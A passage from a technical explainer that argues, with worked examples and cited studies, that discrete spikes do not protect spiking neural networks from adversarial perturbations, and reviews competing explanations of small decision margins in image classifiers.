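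Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moves the decision boundary further from the images and also makes it flatter. These measurements are harder to reconcile with the idea that linearity itself makes classifiers vulnerable, because a flat boundary does no harm if it is far from the images.

### Does a larger image make matters worse?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the second step. If the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, the shift w·δ and the signal w·x both grow with the number of input values, and their ratio, which determines whether the label flips, stays constant.

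To test whether images with more pixels are easier to attack, researchers trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at two image sizes, 28 × 28 and 200 × 200. They made the larger images by interpolating between the original pixels, and added a little noise to both sets. Both classifiers misclassified 2.7% of the test digits. To raise that to 99%, the researchers needed perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both are a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the larger images were no easier to attack, despite having 51 times as many pixels.

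The objection is right that high dimension alone doesn't prove a classifier is vulnerable, because vulnerability also depends on how the image's brightness values relate to the weights. In the 3,072-value example, the shift of 0.96 changes the classification only if it exceeds the score's distance from zero, taking b = 0. If the brightness values vary independently of the weights, with a standard deviation of 0.25, a typical score is only about 0.14 from zero, so the shift is more than enough. If the image is white wherever the weights are positive and black everywhere else, the score is 15.36 and the shift is far too small. As the number of values m grows, the shift grows like m. The score grows only like √m if the added values are independent of the weights, so a smaller change to each value is enough to cross the boundary. If the added values match the weights, the score also grows like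 m, and the change needed stays the same. Interpolation mostly repeats the existing pattern, so the experiment tested the case in which the objection holds.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, in many standard neural network designs, the L1 norm of the loss gradient grows like √m before training. This growth is slower than in the second step, where the weights stay the same size as the input grows, but it still makes larger images easier to attack. Training could change this relationship.

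Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classification problem with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. Each image had 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and weight the pixels in the right half equally. Moving an image to the classifier's boundary means turning the whole right half mid-grey, at which point a person could not name the class either.

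### A boundary tilted towards the data

Real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. According to one explanation, training data constrain where the classifier's boundary crosses that part but do little to constrain its angle. If the boundary tilts until it runs almost alongside the data, it can separate the classes well and still pass very close to every image.

A linear classifier can be accurate and still have a small margin. Suppose one input feature, u, is −1 for every dog and +1 for every cat, and another, v, varies around zero with a standard deviation of only 0.001. The score g = u classifies every animal correctly and gives a typical cat an L2 margin of 1. The score g = u + 100v is practically as accurate, because 100v has a standard deviation of 0.1 and would have to be ten standard deviations from zero to change a label. A typical cat still scores 1, but the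 length of the weight vector w has risen from 1 to about 100, so the cat's margin has dropped to about 0.01. An attacker can therefore change the label by shifting v by about 0.01, even though v is unrelated to whether the animal is a cat or a dog.

Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt as the angle between w and the line joining the average images of the two classes. If the boundary passes midway between those averages, the margin of an average image is half the distance between the two averages multiplied by the cosine of the angle. On the 3s and 7s, the angle depended on regularisation, a setting that discourages a classifier from fitting every training example exactly. The angle rose from about 5% of a right angle with strong regularisation to 92% with weak regularisation. At 92%, the margin is about an eighth of its untilted value. The most tilted classifiers fitted the training digits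 almost perfectly but did worse on new digits than classifiers with moderate regularisation.

Their most extreme case came from whitening, a standard preprocessing step that rescales data so that it varies equally in every direction. Whitening magnifies directions in which the digits hardly vary, including some where the only variation was rounding error. The resulting classifier misclassified only 1.5% of the test digits, yet a change with an L2 norm of about 10⁻¹⁸ could flip a label. With a margin this small, random noise can flip labels too, because even noise 28 times larger than that change is tiny. Imperceptible noise is harmless only when the margin is larger than this.

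The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests because they address different questions. The linear explanation shows how changes too small to matter individually can add up, and why FGSM can find them in a single step. It does not explain why a trained network's score would be so small compared with its weights. Tilting shows how that can happen without much loss of accuracy. In the example with u and v, tilting enlarges w but barely changes the scores.

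Tanay and Griffin hypothesized, but did not show, that tilting gives deep networks small margins. They based this on the resemblance between the noise-like perturbations that fool overfitted linear classifiers and those that fool GoogLeNet. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) adds the conjecture that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. However, directions in which images hardly vary cannot fully explain adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work that found adversarial examples among realistic images as well as just outside that set.

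Another possible explanation is that networks pack more features into a layer than it has units, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They also note that researchers still have no consensus on the fundamental mechanism. Measurements show that the decision boundary is close to the inputs, but the reason it is close depends on training and is still disputed.

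### The score does not have to be smooth

An adversarial example can exist only if the decision boundary lies within the perturbation budget of a correctly classified input, a condition that does not involve a gradient.

Take the linear classifier with 3,072 weights and replace its score with a step function:

h(x) = 1 if g(x) ≥ 0, and h(x) = −1 otherwise.

The new score, h, takes only two values and, like a spiking neuron's output, has no usable gradient. But h and g give every image the same label, except possibly when there is a tie, so they have the same boundary and the same margins. The image that scored 0.5 under g now scores 1, and changing its brightness values by 5 levels with the right signs still flips its label. FGSM could not compute a useful perturbation from h, but the one it computes from g would work equally well on h.

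The step function makes the perturbation harder to find but doesn't move the boundary further away. The proof by Fawzi and colleagues requires only the boundary to be smooth, not the score, and the boundary of h is flat. However, a spiking network contains many such steps across its layers, so its boundary may be much more irregular.

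## Why discrete outputs do not protect a spiking network

The argument that discreteness should protect a spiking network has three steps:

1. A network with finitely many neurons and time steps can produce only finitely many outputs.
2. Its output therefore stays constant in some neighbourhood of almost every input.
3. An imperceptible change to the input therefore cannot alter the output.

The claim about neighbourhoods is true of ordinary spiking networks with direct encoding, but it doesn't follow just from having finitely many outputs. A function that returns 1 for rational numbers and 0 for irrational ones has only two outputs, yet is not constant around any number. This problem doesn't arise in spiking networks because flat surfaces separate the inputs that give different outputs.

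A network's output can be constant around an input x and still change under an imperceptible perturbation. "Constant around x" means that the output stays the same within some positive distance r(x) of x. The definition sets no minimum for r(x), which could be 50 brightness levels for one image and a thousandth of a level for another. Ruling out adversarial examples requires showing that r(x) exceeds the perturbation budget, and counting the possible outputs does not show that.

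For example, the linear classifier with 3,072 weights gave the same label under any change of up to about 4 brightness levels per value, but a change of 5 levels fooled it.

Discrete spikes alone cannot guarantee protection, because a spiking network can reproduce a conventional network's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues proved that a spiking network with two hidden layers and a single time step can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set to any desired accuracy. Suppose a conventional network labels an image x correctly and an altered copy x′ wrongly, and its top score leads the runner-up by at least 0.2 on both. By the theorem, there is a spiking network whose scores all lie within 0.09 of the conventional network's. It therefore labels both images as the conventional network does, so the same perturbation fools it. The construction in the proof is impractical for photographs,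 because it divides the input space into small cubes and can use one neuron per cube. Ten cubes along each of 3,072 axes would require 10³⁰⁷² neurons.

### Constant regions with flat sides

Nguyen and colleagues also worked out the shape of a spiking network's constant regions, which are sets of inputs that all give exactly the same output. With direct encoding, a neuron in the first layer receives the same summed input at every step, I = w·x + b, where b is a learned constant called the bias. If the neuron starts at zero, its potential at step t is

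V[t] = (1 + β + … + βᵗ⁻¹)·I − θ·(β·s[t−1] + β²·s[t−2] + … + βᵗ⁻¹·s[1]),

where s[k] is 1 if the neuron fired at step k and 0 if it did not. The neuron fires when V[t] reaches θ, which happens when I reaches a value that depends only on β, θ and the earlier spikes. The pixels enter the formula only through I. Every boundary at which the neuron's output changes is therefore a flat surface on which w·x is constant, and all these surfaces are parallel because they share the same w.

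With one time step, a neuron has a single boundary, at I = θ, and the network is equivalent to a threshold network, whose units output 1 when their weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. More time steps add parallel boundaries. Nguyen and colleagues proved that a neuron divides the input space into at most (T² + T + 2)/2 regions over T steps. For T = 4, the maximum is 11 regions, fewer than the 2⁴ = 16 possible sequences of spikes and silences.

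The neuron with β = 0.5 and θ = 1 produces seven different sequences in four steps. The last column of the table assumes that the neuron has 3,072 weights, each +0.01 or −0.01. With these weights, moving every brightness value one level in the direction that raises I adds 0.12 to I.

| Summed input I | Steps with a spike | Spike count | Width of the range, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|
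| below 0.533 | none | 0 | – |
| 0.533 to 0.571 | 4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.571 to 0.667 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.667 to 0.857 | 2 and 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.857 to 0.933 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.933 to 1 | 2, 3 and 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 1 or more | all four | 4 | – |

The output is constant within each range, as the argument from discreteness requires. But a change of less than two levels per value is enough to cross any of the five middle ranges completely.

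Later layers receive only the first layer's spikes, so they cannot distinguish two images that produce the same first-layer spikes at every time step. Adding layers can merge regions but not split them. If the first layer has no more neurons than the image has brightness values, the maximum number of regions is the maximum for one neuron raised to the power of the number of neurons. For 20 neurons, that is about a million regions with one time step and about 7 × 10²⁰ with four.

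We can infer little about margins from these numbers. Regions can differ greatly in size, and most of the surfaces between them need not separate two labels. Trained networks may also have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum. Nguyen and colleagues trained small networks to separate points on either side of a line. With two time steps and four first-layer neurons, the theoretical maximum is 67 regions. Across five random starts, the most they counted in the first layer was 59 before training and 12 afterwards.

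They also observed that the regions seem to get narrower as the number of time steps grows. For example, take a neuron with no leak (β = 1), a threshold of θ = 1 and an input I between 0 and 1. Its spike count after T steps is T·I rounded down, so the count changes when I crosses 1/T, 2/T, 3/T and so on. With 100 steps, each count covers an input range of only 0.01, and the count divided by T is almost equal to I. More time steps therefore bring the neuron's output closer to that of a ReLU.

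With direct encoding, a perturbation has no effect unless it changes at least one first-layer spike. This gives little protection because first layers are large. For example, a layer that applies 64 filters at every position of a 32 × 32 image has 65,536 neurons. If they all behaved like the neuron in the table and their inputs were evenly distributed between 0 and 1, about 700 of them would be within 0.001 of a boundary. Almost any perturbation would then change some spikes, and the label would stay the same only if later layers mapped the altered patterns to the same class as the original.

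### Two neurons and one brightness level

An example with two neurons shows how an imperceptible change can flip a label. Suppose output neurons A and B represent "cat" and "dog", and the classifier counts their spikes over four steps. Both neurons have β = 0.5, θ = 1 and a bias of 0.55. Neuron A has 3,072 weights, each +0.01 or −0.01, and neuron B has the same weights with opposite signs. For a certain image, the weighted sum is 0.05 for A and −0.05 for B, so adding the bias gives inputs of 0.60 and 0.50. A fires once and B never fires, so the label is "cat".

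An attacker now subtracts 1/255 from every value that has a positive weight in A and adds 1/255 to every value that has a negative weight. This lowers A's input by 0.12, to 0.48, and raises B's to 0.62. A no longer fires and B fires once, so the spike counts change from 1:0 to 0:1 and the label is "dog". Viewers in Redgrave and Czajka's test nearly always missed changes of 1/255.

If the attacker chose the signs at random, the inputs would typically move by about 0.002. B needs an increase about 15 times as large, 0.033, before it fires. The contrast between chosen and random directions is the same as for a linear classifier, because both neurons add up their inputs linearly before applying a threshold.

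The spikes absorb some of the change, since none of them moves until the perturbation reaches about a quarter of a level per value. A conventional classifier that has the same weights and picks the larger of the two inputs changes its label at 0.42 levels. In the spiking classifier, B begins to fire at 0.28 levels, which produces a 1:1 tie, and A stops firing at 0.55 levels. The spiking classifier's margin is therefore 0.55 levels if it resolves ties in favour of "cat" and 0.28 if it resolves them in favour of "dog". The threshold moves the decision boundary slightly, and this can make the margin either larger or smaller than the conventional classifier's.

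The weights in this example are invented. They show that a spiking classifier can have a tiny margin, not that training produces one.

### How flipped spikes spread

In a deeper network, a flipped spike also affects later time steps and later layers. The effect over time occurs even in a single neuron. If the input to the neuron from the table rises from 0.66 to 0.67, the neuron fires at steps 2 and 4 instead of step 3, so three of its four outputs change. The spike at step 2 lowers the potential, which prevents the spike at step 3.

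The neurons in the next layer receive each flipped spike at the full weight of its connection, however small the change in the pixels was. A disturbance that stays below the threshold disappears for that time step, though it may linger in the potential, while one that crosses the threshold arrives at full size. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) illustrates this with the potentials of neurons under attack. Only neurons near their threshold changed their spikes, and those flips passed through later layers and altered the final output. (Some defences therefore train the potentials to stay away from the threshold.)

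Whether a whole layer reduces or enlarges a disturbance depends on how many of its neurons flip. Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023), in *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, calculated this for simple threshold units with random weights. Each unit outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sign of its weighted sum, and the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution. If a share v of a unit's inputs flip, the probability that its output flips is

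(2/π)·arctan √(v/(1 − v)).

The formula has a geometric explanation. The random weights define a flat boundary with a random orientation, and the chance that it passes between two inputs is proportional to the angle between them. When v is small, the formula gives about 0.64·√v, which is much larger than v itself. In a wide network that starts with 1% of its inputs flipped, the expected shares are:

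| | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flipped | 1% | 6% | 16% | 26% | 34% | 40% |

The share approaches 50%, at which point the two patterns have nothing to do with each other.

In layer 1, about 94% of the units give the same output despite the change. The rest flip from one extreme to the other, which is enough to increase the L2 distance between the two patterns, relative to the length of the input, from 0.20 to about 0.51. A linear layer with the same random weights would leave it at about 0.20. These threshold units therefore amplify small disturbances, which the argument for protection assumes they suppress.

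This also shows where Eshraghian and colleagues' comparison with a digital signal on a noisy cable can fail. A digital signal survives noise because engineers keep the voltages for 0 and 1 far from the threshold between them. But a neuron's potential can take any value, including values just below the threshold.

The effect of spreading flips on the label depends on the network's depth. Jonasson and colleagues proved that if the number of layers is fixed and the final readout is itself stable, a small enough share of random flips rarely changes the label. If the number of layers grows with the width, the labels before and after the flips become almost unrelated. In the extreme case, for a broad class of readouts, about half of all inputs that differ from a given input in a single position receive a different label. They also found that strong correlations between the weights of different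 units can keep a deep network stable, and proposed these correlations as a rough model of the effect of training. The units they studied have no time steps or biases, so these results describe a tendency of threshold units rather than the behaviour of a trained spiking classifier.

Measurements in spiking networks also suggest that discrete outputs do not protect them. *Burst Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) counted how many neurons switched between active and inactive under Gaussian noise. In networks with ordinary binary spikes, the rate of switching increased markedly across the layers as the noise grew stronger. The paper's proposed remedy makes the network less discrete by letting a neuron emit several spikes within a short window, so its output changes in smaller jumps.

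### Random flips and chosen flips

The strongest theoretical result in favour of spiking classifiers, from *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (Araya, Datres and Kutyniok, 2025), concerns random networks. These networks have integrate-and-fire neurons without a leak, n inputs of +1 or −1, random normal weights and a label based on spike counts. If two inputs differ in at most about √n positions, the probability that a random network gives them different labels falls to zero as the network gets wider, for a fixed number of layers and time steps. For an input with 3,072 values, √n is about 55.

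The proof begins with one neuron. For an input that stays the same over time, the chance that the neuron's output differs at step t is at most proportional to t²·√v, where v is the share of flipped inputs. The proof then counts, layer by layer, the neurons whose outputs differ at any step. Their share can grow with every layer, but with a fixed number of layers it still shrinks towards zero as n grows.

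The convergence the theorem guarantees is extremely slow. For three layers, the main term falls only as the 256th root of n, and a logarithmic factor more than cancels this decrease at any feasible width. The experiments are therefore better evidence about real networks. Araya and colleagues tested random networks with five layers and up to 10,000 inputs and found that depth increased their sensitivity by less than the theorem allows.

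They also trained three-layer spiking networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 100 time steps. They perturbed each test image 100 times, flipping each value with a probability between 1/n and 1/√n, and recorded how often the label changed. The trained networks changed their labels less often than random ones did. The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-10, where training accuracy was also lower (84%, compared with 98% on MNIST).

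These results are about noise. In the theorem, the two inputs are fixed before the weights are drawn at random, so the draw does not favor weights that separate that pair. An attacker sees the weights first and then chooses the second input. There are more than 10¹¹⁸ ways to flip 55 of the 3,072 positions. Even if only one in a billion of these changed the label, the attacker would have more than 10¹⁰⁹ to choose from.

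Choosing which inputs to flip greatly reduces the number of flips needed to change a threshold unit's output. Suppose a unit has n inputs of +1 or −1 and random weights with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Its weighted sum then has a standard deviation of 1, so it typically has to move by about 1 to cross the threshold. About half of the inputs would move the sum in the direction the attacker wants if flipped, each by twice the size of its weight, or about 1.6/√n on average. The attacker therefore needs about √n/1.6 flips. For n = 3,072 this is 35 flips, or about 1% of the inputs, and choosing the largest weights reduces it to about 10. If the 35 flips were random, their effects would mostly cancel and the sum would typically move by only 0.2. Moving it by 1 with random flips would typically require flipping about a quarter of the inputs.

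With the same weights, flipping about √n randomly chosen inputs therefore usually leaves this unit's output unchanged, while flipping about √n deliberately chosen inputs is enough to change it. The calculation shows that stability under random flips does not rule out a similar weakness in deep spiking networks, but it does not prove that √n chosen flips will change the label of every such network. Araya and colleagues also leave adversarial robustness to future work, along with the distance to the nearest input that has a different label. They explain that their bound is too weak to determine that distance because the number of candidate inputs grows exponentially.

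### Decision trees and binarised networks

If discreteness protected classifiers, it should also protect ensembles of decision trees, which are discrete at every step. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.4, and the results determine which fixed number it outputs. The ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees and takes its label from the sign of the total. Its output is constant on box-shaped regions, and its gradient is zero wherever it is defined.

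Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, measured the margins of tree ensembles without gradients. They represented each question in the ensemble as a yes-or-no variable and used an optimisation program to find the smallest change to the image that reverses the sign of the total. Unlike PGD, this method finds the true minimum when it finishes, so a poor gradient cannot make a classifier look more robust than it is.

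The task was to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. An ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it, misclassified 0.25% of the test digits. A random forest, which combines trees trained independently, misclassified 0.20%, and two linear classifiers each misclassified 1.5%. But on 100 digits that every model classified correctly, the two tree ensembles were the easiest to fool under all four measures of change (L0, L1, L2 and L∞), and very small L1 or L2 changes were enough to fool them.

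The comparison is weaker for a conventional neural network and one other model, because the researchers had to use approximate searches, which can overestimate the margin. But they calculated exact margins for both the trees and the linear classifiers, so the search method does not explain why the trees' margins were smaller than the linear classifiers'. Kantchelian and colleagues also considered the result a problem for Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, since tree ensembles are extremely non-linear.

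They then trained a new boosted ensemble on more than 11 million perturbed digits, each with up to 28 changed pixels. The new ensemble was the hardest of all the models to fool by changing a few pixels, but easier to fool than the original under the other three norms. The two ensembles were equally discrete, so discreteness cannot explain why their robustness differed.

Binarised networks are closer to spiking networks because their hidden units have only two possible outputs, +1 or −1, much as a spiking neuron either fires or doesn't in a single time step. Most of their weights are also +1 or −1. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, compared them with conventional networks on MNIST, using two FGSM attacks. One used the target network's own gradients, with a surrogate gradient for the step function. The other used perturbations computed on a conventional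 network trained to imitate the target. The table gives the accuracy remaining at ε = 0.3 for networks with 256 filters in the first layer.

| Network | Attack with its own gradients | Attack through an imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 17% | 73% |
| Binarised | 78% | 39% |
| Binarised, with rescaled activations | 16% | 54% |

The binarised network's 78% accuracy in the middle column is a sign of gradient masking, in which a network looks robust only because the attack gets poor gradients. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it, yet the binarised network did much worse against perturbations computed on the imitation. Galloway and colleagues traced part of the problem to the size of the scores. In their binarised network with 64 filters, the scores were about four times as large as in the conventional one, which made the gradient of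 the loss almost vanish. Multiplying the hidden activations by a small learned number corrected this while still leaving each unit only two possible outputs, and accuracy under attack fell to 16%, about the same as for the conventional network.

Some evidence is more favourable to binarisation. Under a stronger attack aimed at a particular wrong label, nearly all the conventional networks dropped to zero accuracy within 100 iterations, while binarised ones still had about 19% after 1,000. Galloway and colleagues suspect that jumps in the binarised networks' gradients caused this difference. If so, the attack may have failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

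Later tests do not show a consistent advantage either. *ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested seven kinds of binarised network. When attackers had full access to the network, the results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were opposite. Binarised networks were consistently more robust when attackers lacked that access, although they were less robust in the MNIST experiment above.

In experiments by Galloway and colleagues, adversarial training had a much larger and clearer effect on robustness than binarisation. Training the 256-filter networks on PGD perturbations raised their accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3 to 85% for the conventional network and 86% for the rescaled binarised one. With 64 filters, the conventional network reached 80% and the binarised one 67%.

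## Why training leaves the boundary close to the data

In Galloway and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training changed robustness far more than binarisation did. This suggests that a network's margins depend more on how it was trained than on what its units output. Boundary tilting is one explanation of why ordinary training leaves the boundary so close to the images, and four others compete with it or add to it. These explanations apply to spiking networks only if their premises hold for units that send spikes instead of continuous values.

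### Patterns that predict the class but break easily

In the earlier tilting example, the input feature v was unrelated to whether the animal was a cat or a dog. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs also contain faint patterns that do correlate with the class. On their account, networks learn these patterns because they help with classification, and adversarial perturbations work by changing them.

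A feature, in their definition, is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y·f(x) > 0,

and robust if it stays useful when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for every input:

average of [the minimum over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A fragile feature is useful but not robust. (Ilyas and colleagues call it "non-robust".)

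Such a feature can be very accurate. Suppose each of the 3,072 brightness values in cat pictures averages 0.01 (about 2.5/255) above or below its usual level, following a fixed pattern of signs, and dog pictures show the opposite pattern. Each value also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, so a single value is almost useless on its own. But if a classifier measures each value from its usual level, multiplies it by the pattern's sign and adds up the results, the total averages +31 for cats and −31 for dogs, with a standard deviation of about 14. The sign of the total gives the right class about 98.7% of the time. An attacker who moves every value in a cat picture by 8/255 against the pattern lowers the total by 96, which makes the classifier label nearly every cat a dog.

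To find out whether real perturbations carry this kind of information, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on deliberately mislabelled pictures:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose a target class, say "cat".
2. Perturb the image within a small budget until an ordinary conventional network labels it "cat". To a person it still shows a dog.
3. Put the altered picture in a new training set with the label "cat".
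4. Do the same for the other images, then train a fresh network on the new set alone.
5. Test that network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

The second network scored much higher than the roughly 10% expected from guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the perturbations contained information useful for classification and were not just quirks of the first network.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
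|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the random version, a perturbation towards "cat" might add a faint trace of something robustly cat-like, and a follow-up analysis that Ilyas and colleagues cite did get a small amount of test accuracy from such traces. The fixed version mostly avoids this problem. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns from the visible animal will call a test dog "cat". The 43.7% accuracy is therefore lower but more convincing, because the network reached it even though the visible animals in the training set were misleading.

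In a second experiment, the researchers started from an unrelated picture for each training image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the training image. Ordinary training on the adjusted pictures produced a classifier with good accuracy on both clean and attacked images. When they used an ordinary network to make the pictures instead, the classifier was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness. So the same training method can give different margins when the data contain different features.

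The explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a new network learns nothing from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), which repeats the relabelling experiment, calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. The relabelling result also has a competing interpretation, discussed below with superposition.

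The same argument applies to a spiking classifier trained on the same pictures with the same kind of loss, provided that its spikes can represent the faint patterns. The features are functions of the picture, whatever type of neuron the classifier uses, and a loss that rewards only accuracy does not penalize fragile features.

### A few errors in many dimensions

A geometric explanation assumes only that the classifier makes some errors and that the inputs have many dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues associate this type of argument with *Adversarial Spheres*, by Justin Gilmer and co-authors. The argument relies on a fact about volume in high dimensions, which is easiest to state for inputs whose m values are independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation σ.

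Suppose a classifier gets 1% of these inputs wrong. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the misclassified region has the fewest inputs near it when it is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat surface. A half-space that contains 1% of the inputs begins 2.33σ from the centre, so half of all inputs lie within 2.33σ of the half-space. If the misclassified region has any other shape, even many scattered specks, at least half of all inputs lie within that distance of it.

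With σ = 0.25, the L2 distance to an error is 0.58, or about 2.7 brightness levels per value if the change is spread evenly over 3,072 values. Two randomly chosen inputs are about 19.6 apart, and adding dimensions increases that distance but not the distance to an error. Reducing the error rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, raises the distance to an error only from 0.58 to 0.93.

The assumption about the data is the weak point. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so photographs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and the guarantee depends on the direction with the most variation. If the same total variance were concentrated equally in 30 directions, the standard deviation in each would be about 2.5 and the guaranteed distance 5.9. That is close to the L2 distance of 6 that Sharif and colleagues tested, and a perturbation that large is almost certainly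 visible. The theorem would still hold, but it would no longer guarantee an imperceptible perturbation.

The argument from high dimension applies to every classifier that makes mistakes on high-dimensional inputs, including people, so it cannot explain why one classifier has larger margins than another. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, yet it moves the boundary away from the images. Ilyas and colleagues also improved robustness by altering the training images without changing the number of pixels. High dimension therefore makes small margins possible, but something about the data or training must produce them.

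The same argument applies to spiking networks because the theorem covers sets of any shape. With direct encoding, the inputs that a spiking network misclassifies form a collection of flat-sided regions, and the network's output is constant within each one.

### A preference for small weights

Ordinary training sometimes fails to produce a robust classifier even when one exists. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial problem with many perfectly accurate classifiers, at least one of which is also perfectly robust. Training with any standard loss produces an accurate but fragile classifier, and only robust training produces a robust one.

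One possible cause is that training tends to find solutions with small weights. Suppose there are 100 training inputs, 50 in each class, all of length R and at right angles to one another. A conventional network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can classify them in at least two ways.

The first design gives each training example its own hidden unit, with a bias that keeps the unit silent unless the input is fairly close to that example. No perturbation shorter than R/2 moves a training example to the boundary.

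In the second design, each class has a single hidden unit whose weights are proportional to the sum of that class's 50 examples. This design also classifies every training input correctly, with the same scores as the first. But an attacker can subtract 1% of each of the 50 examples in the input's own class from the input and add 1% of each of the 50 in the other class. This perturbation has length R/10 and makes the two units respond equally, which puts the input on the boundary.

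To produce scores of +1 and −1, ignoring biases, the first design needs a sum of squared weights of at least 400/R, while the second needs at least about 28/R. Weight decay, a standard training setting, penalises this sum, so it favours the second design, whose margin is a fifth as large.

Small weights are not always harmful. In a linear classifier, smaller weights that give the same score produce a larger margin, which is consistent with the lower tilt that Tanay and Griffin found under strong regularisation. The harm in the example comes from the hidden layer, where sharing units allows smaller weights. The example shows that the bias can matter, but not how much it matters for photographs, because photographs are far from being at right angles to one another.

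Of the four explanations, this one depends most on continuous activations. If a ReLU unit's bias and incoming weights double and its outgoing weight halves, the network computes the same function. The calculation above uses this rescaling to find the version of each design with the smallest sum of squared weights. A spiking neuron cannot be rescaled this way, because its spike has a fixed size. In the example, threshold units that receive twice their threshold from each of their own training inputs would need the same sum of squared incoming weights in both designs, so only the outgoing weights would give the shared design a smaller total. Training may have a similar bias in spiking networks, but results about ReLU networks do not establish this.

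### Features that share directions

Gorton and Lewis's explanation, that networks pack more features into a layer than it has units, is called superposition. The network gives each feature a direction, and some of the directions have to overlap. Suppose the layer's activity is the sum of features with strengths aᵢ along directions vᵢ of length 1. Reading off feature j then gives

aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over all the other features.

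The second part is interference. It is usually small because few features are active in any one picture, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading. Many small contributions add up across features, as they do across pixels.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on an artificial task. Each input lists pieces of evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence, so the researchers could recompute it after any perturbation. A linear network that had to pass the evidence through fewer than k units still reached over 95% accuracy. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps between the class directions, with a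 cosine of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about 0 for random directions. With k units, the class directions became perpendicular and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples, because every perturbation that changed the predicted class also changed the correct one.

They then turned to vision transformers, image classifiers that split an image into patches and pass information between them. On CIFAR-10, they narrowed the layer before the output to between 2 and 10 units and tested whether the overlaps predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes it did not target. The correlation was 0.89 with 2 units and 0.16 with 10. But the 2-unit network, where the explanation worked best, was also the least like a normal classifier. It classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the 10-unit network.

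Stevinson and colleagues partly answer this with networks that had no such bottleneck. Stronger weight decay reduced the layer's effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This links superposition to the preference for small weights, but the result concerns which scores an attack disturbs, not the size of the margin. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

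Evidence from an ordinary image network is less direct, because Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network and see whether its robustness changed. Instead, they applied a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits a layer's activity into candidate features, to ResNet18. In the network's last stage, images perturbed with PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones. The activity of adversarially trained versions was also easier to split into features, which suggests less superposition.

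Stevinson and colleagues also offer another explanation for the results with relabelled pictures. A new network trained on pictures perturbed towards "cat" might learn about cats because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. Ilyas and colleagues prefer the explanation that the picture itself contains a fragile clue. The results of the relabelling experiment alone are consistent with both. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with.

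Interference can occur in a spiking neuron because contributions add up in its membrane potential. The premise that an attacker can raise 100 features by 0.1 each is harder to satisfy. The first layer's potentials vary continuously with the pixels, but later layers receive whole spikes. A feature can still change in fairly fine steps if it is spread over hundreds of neurons and several time steps, but not if only a few neurons carry it. Both studies tested only conventional networks.

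### What a converted network inherits

Some spiking networks get their decision boundary from a conventional network. Engineers train the conventional network, then copy its weights into a spiking one. This method, called conversion, works because a spiking neuron's firing rate can approximate a ReLU's output.

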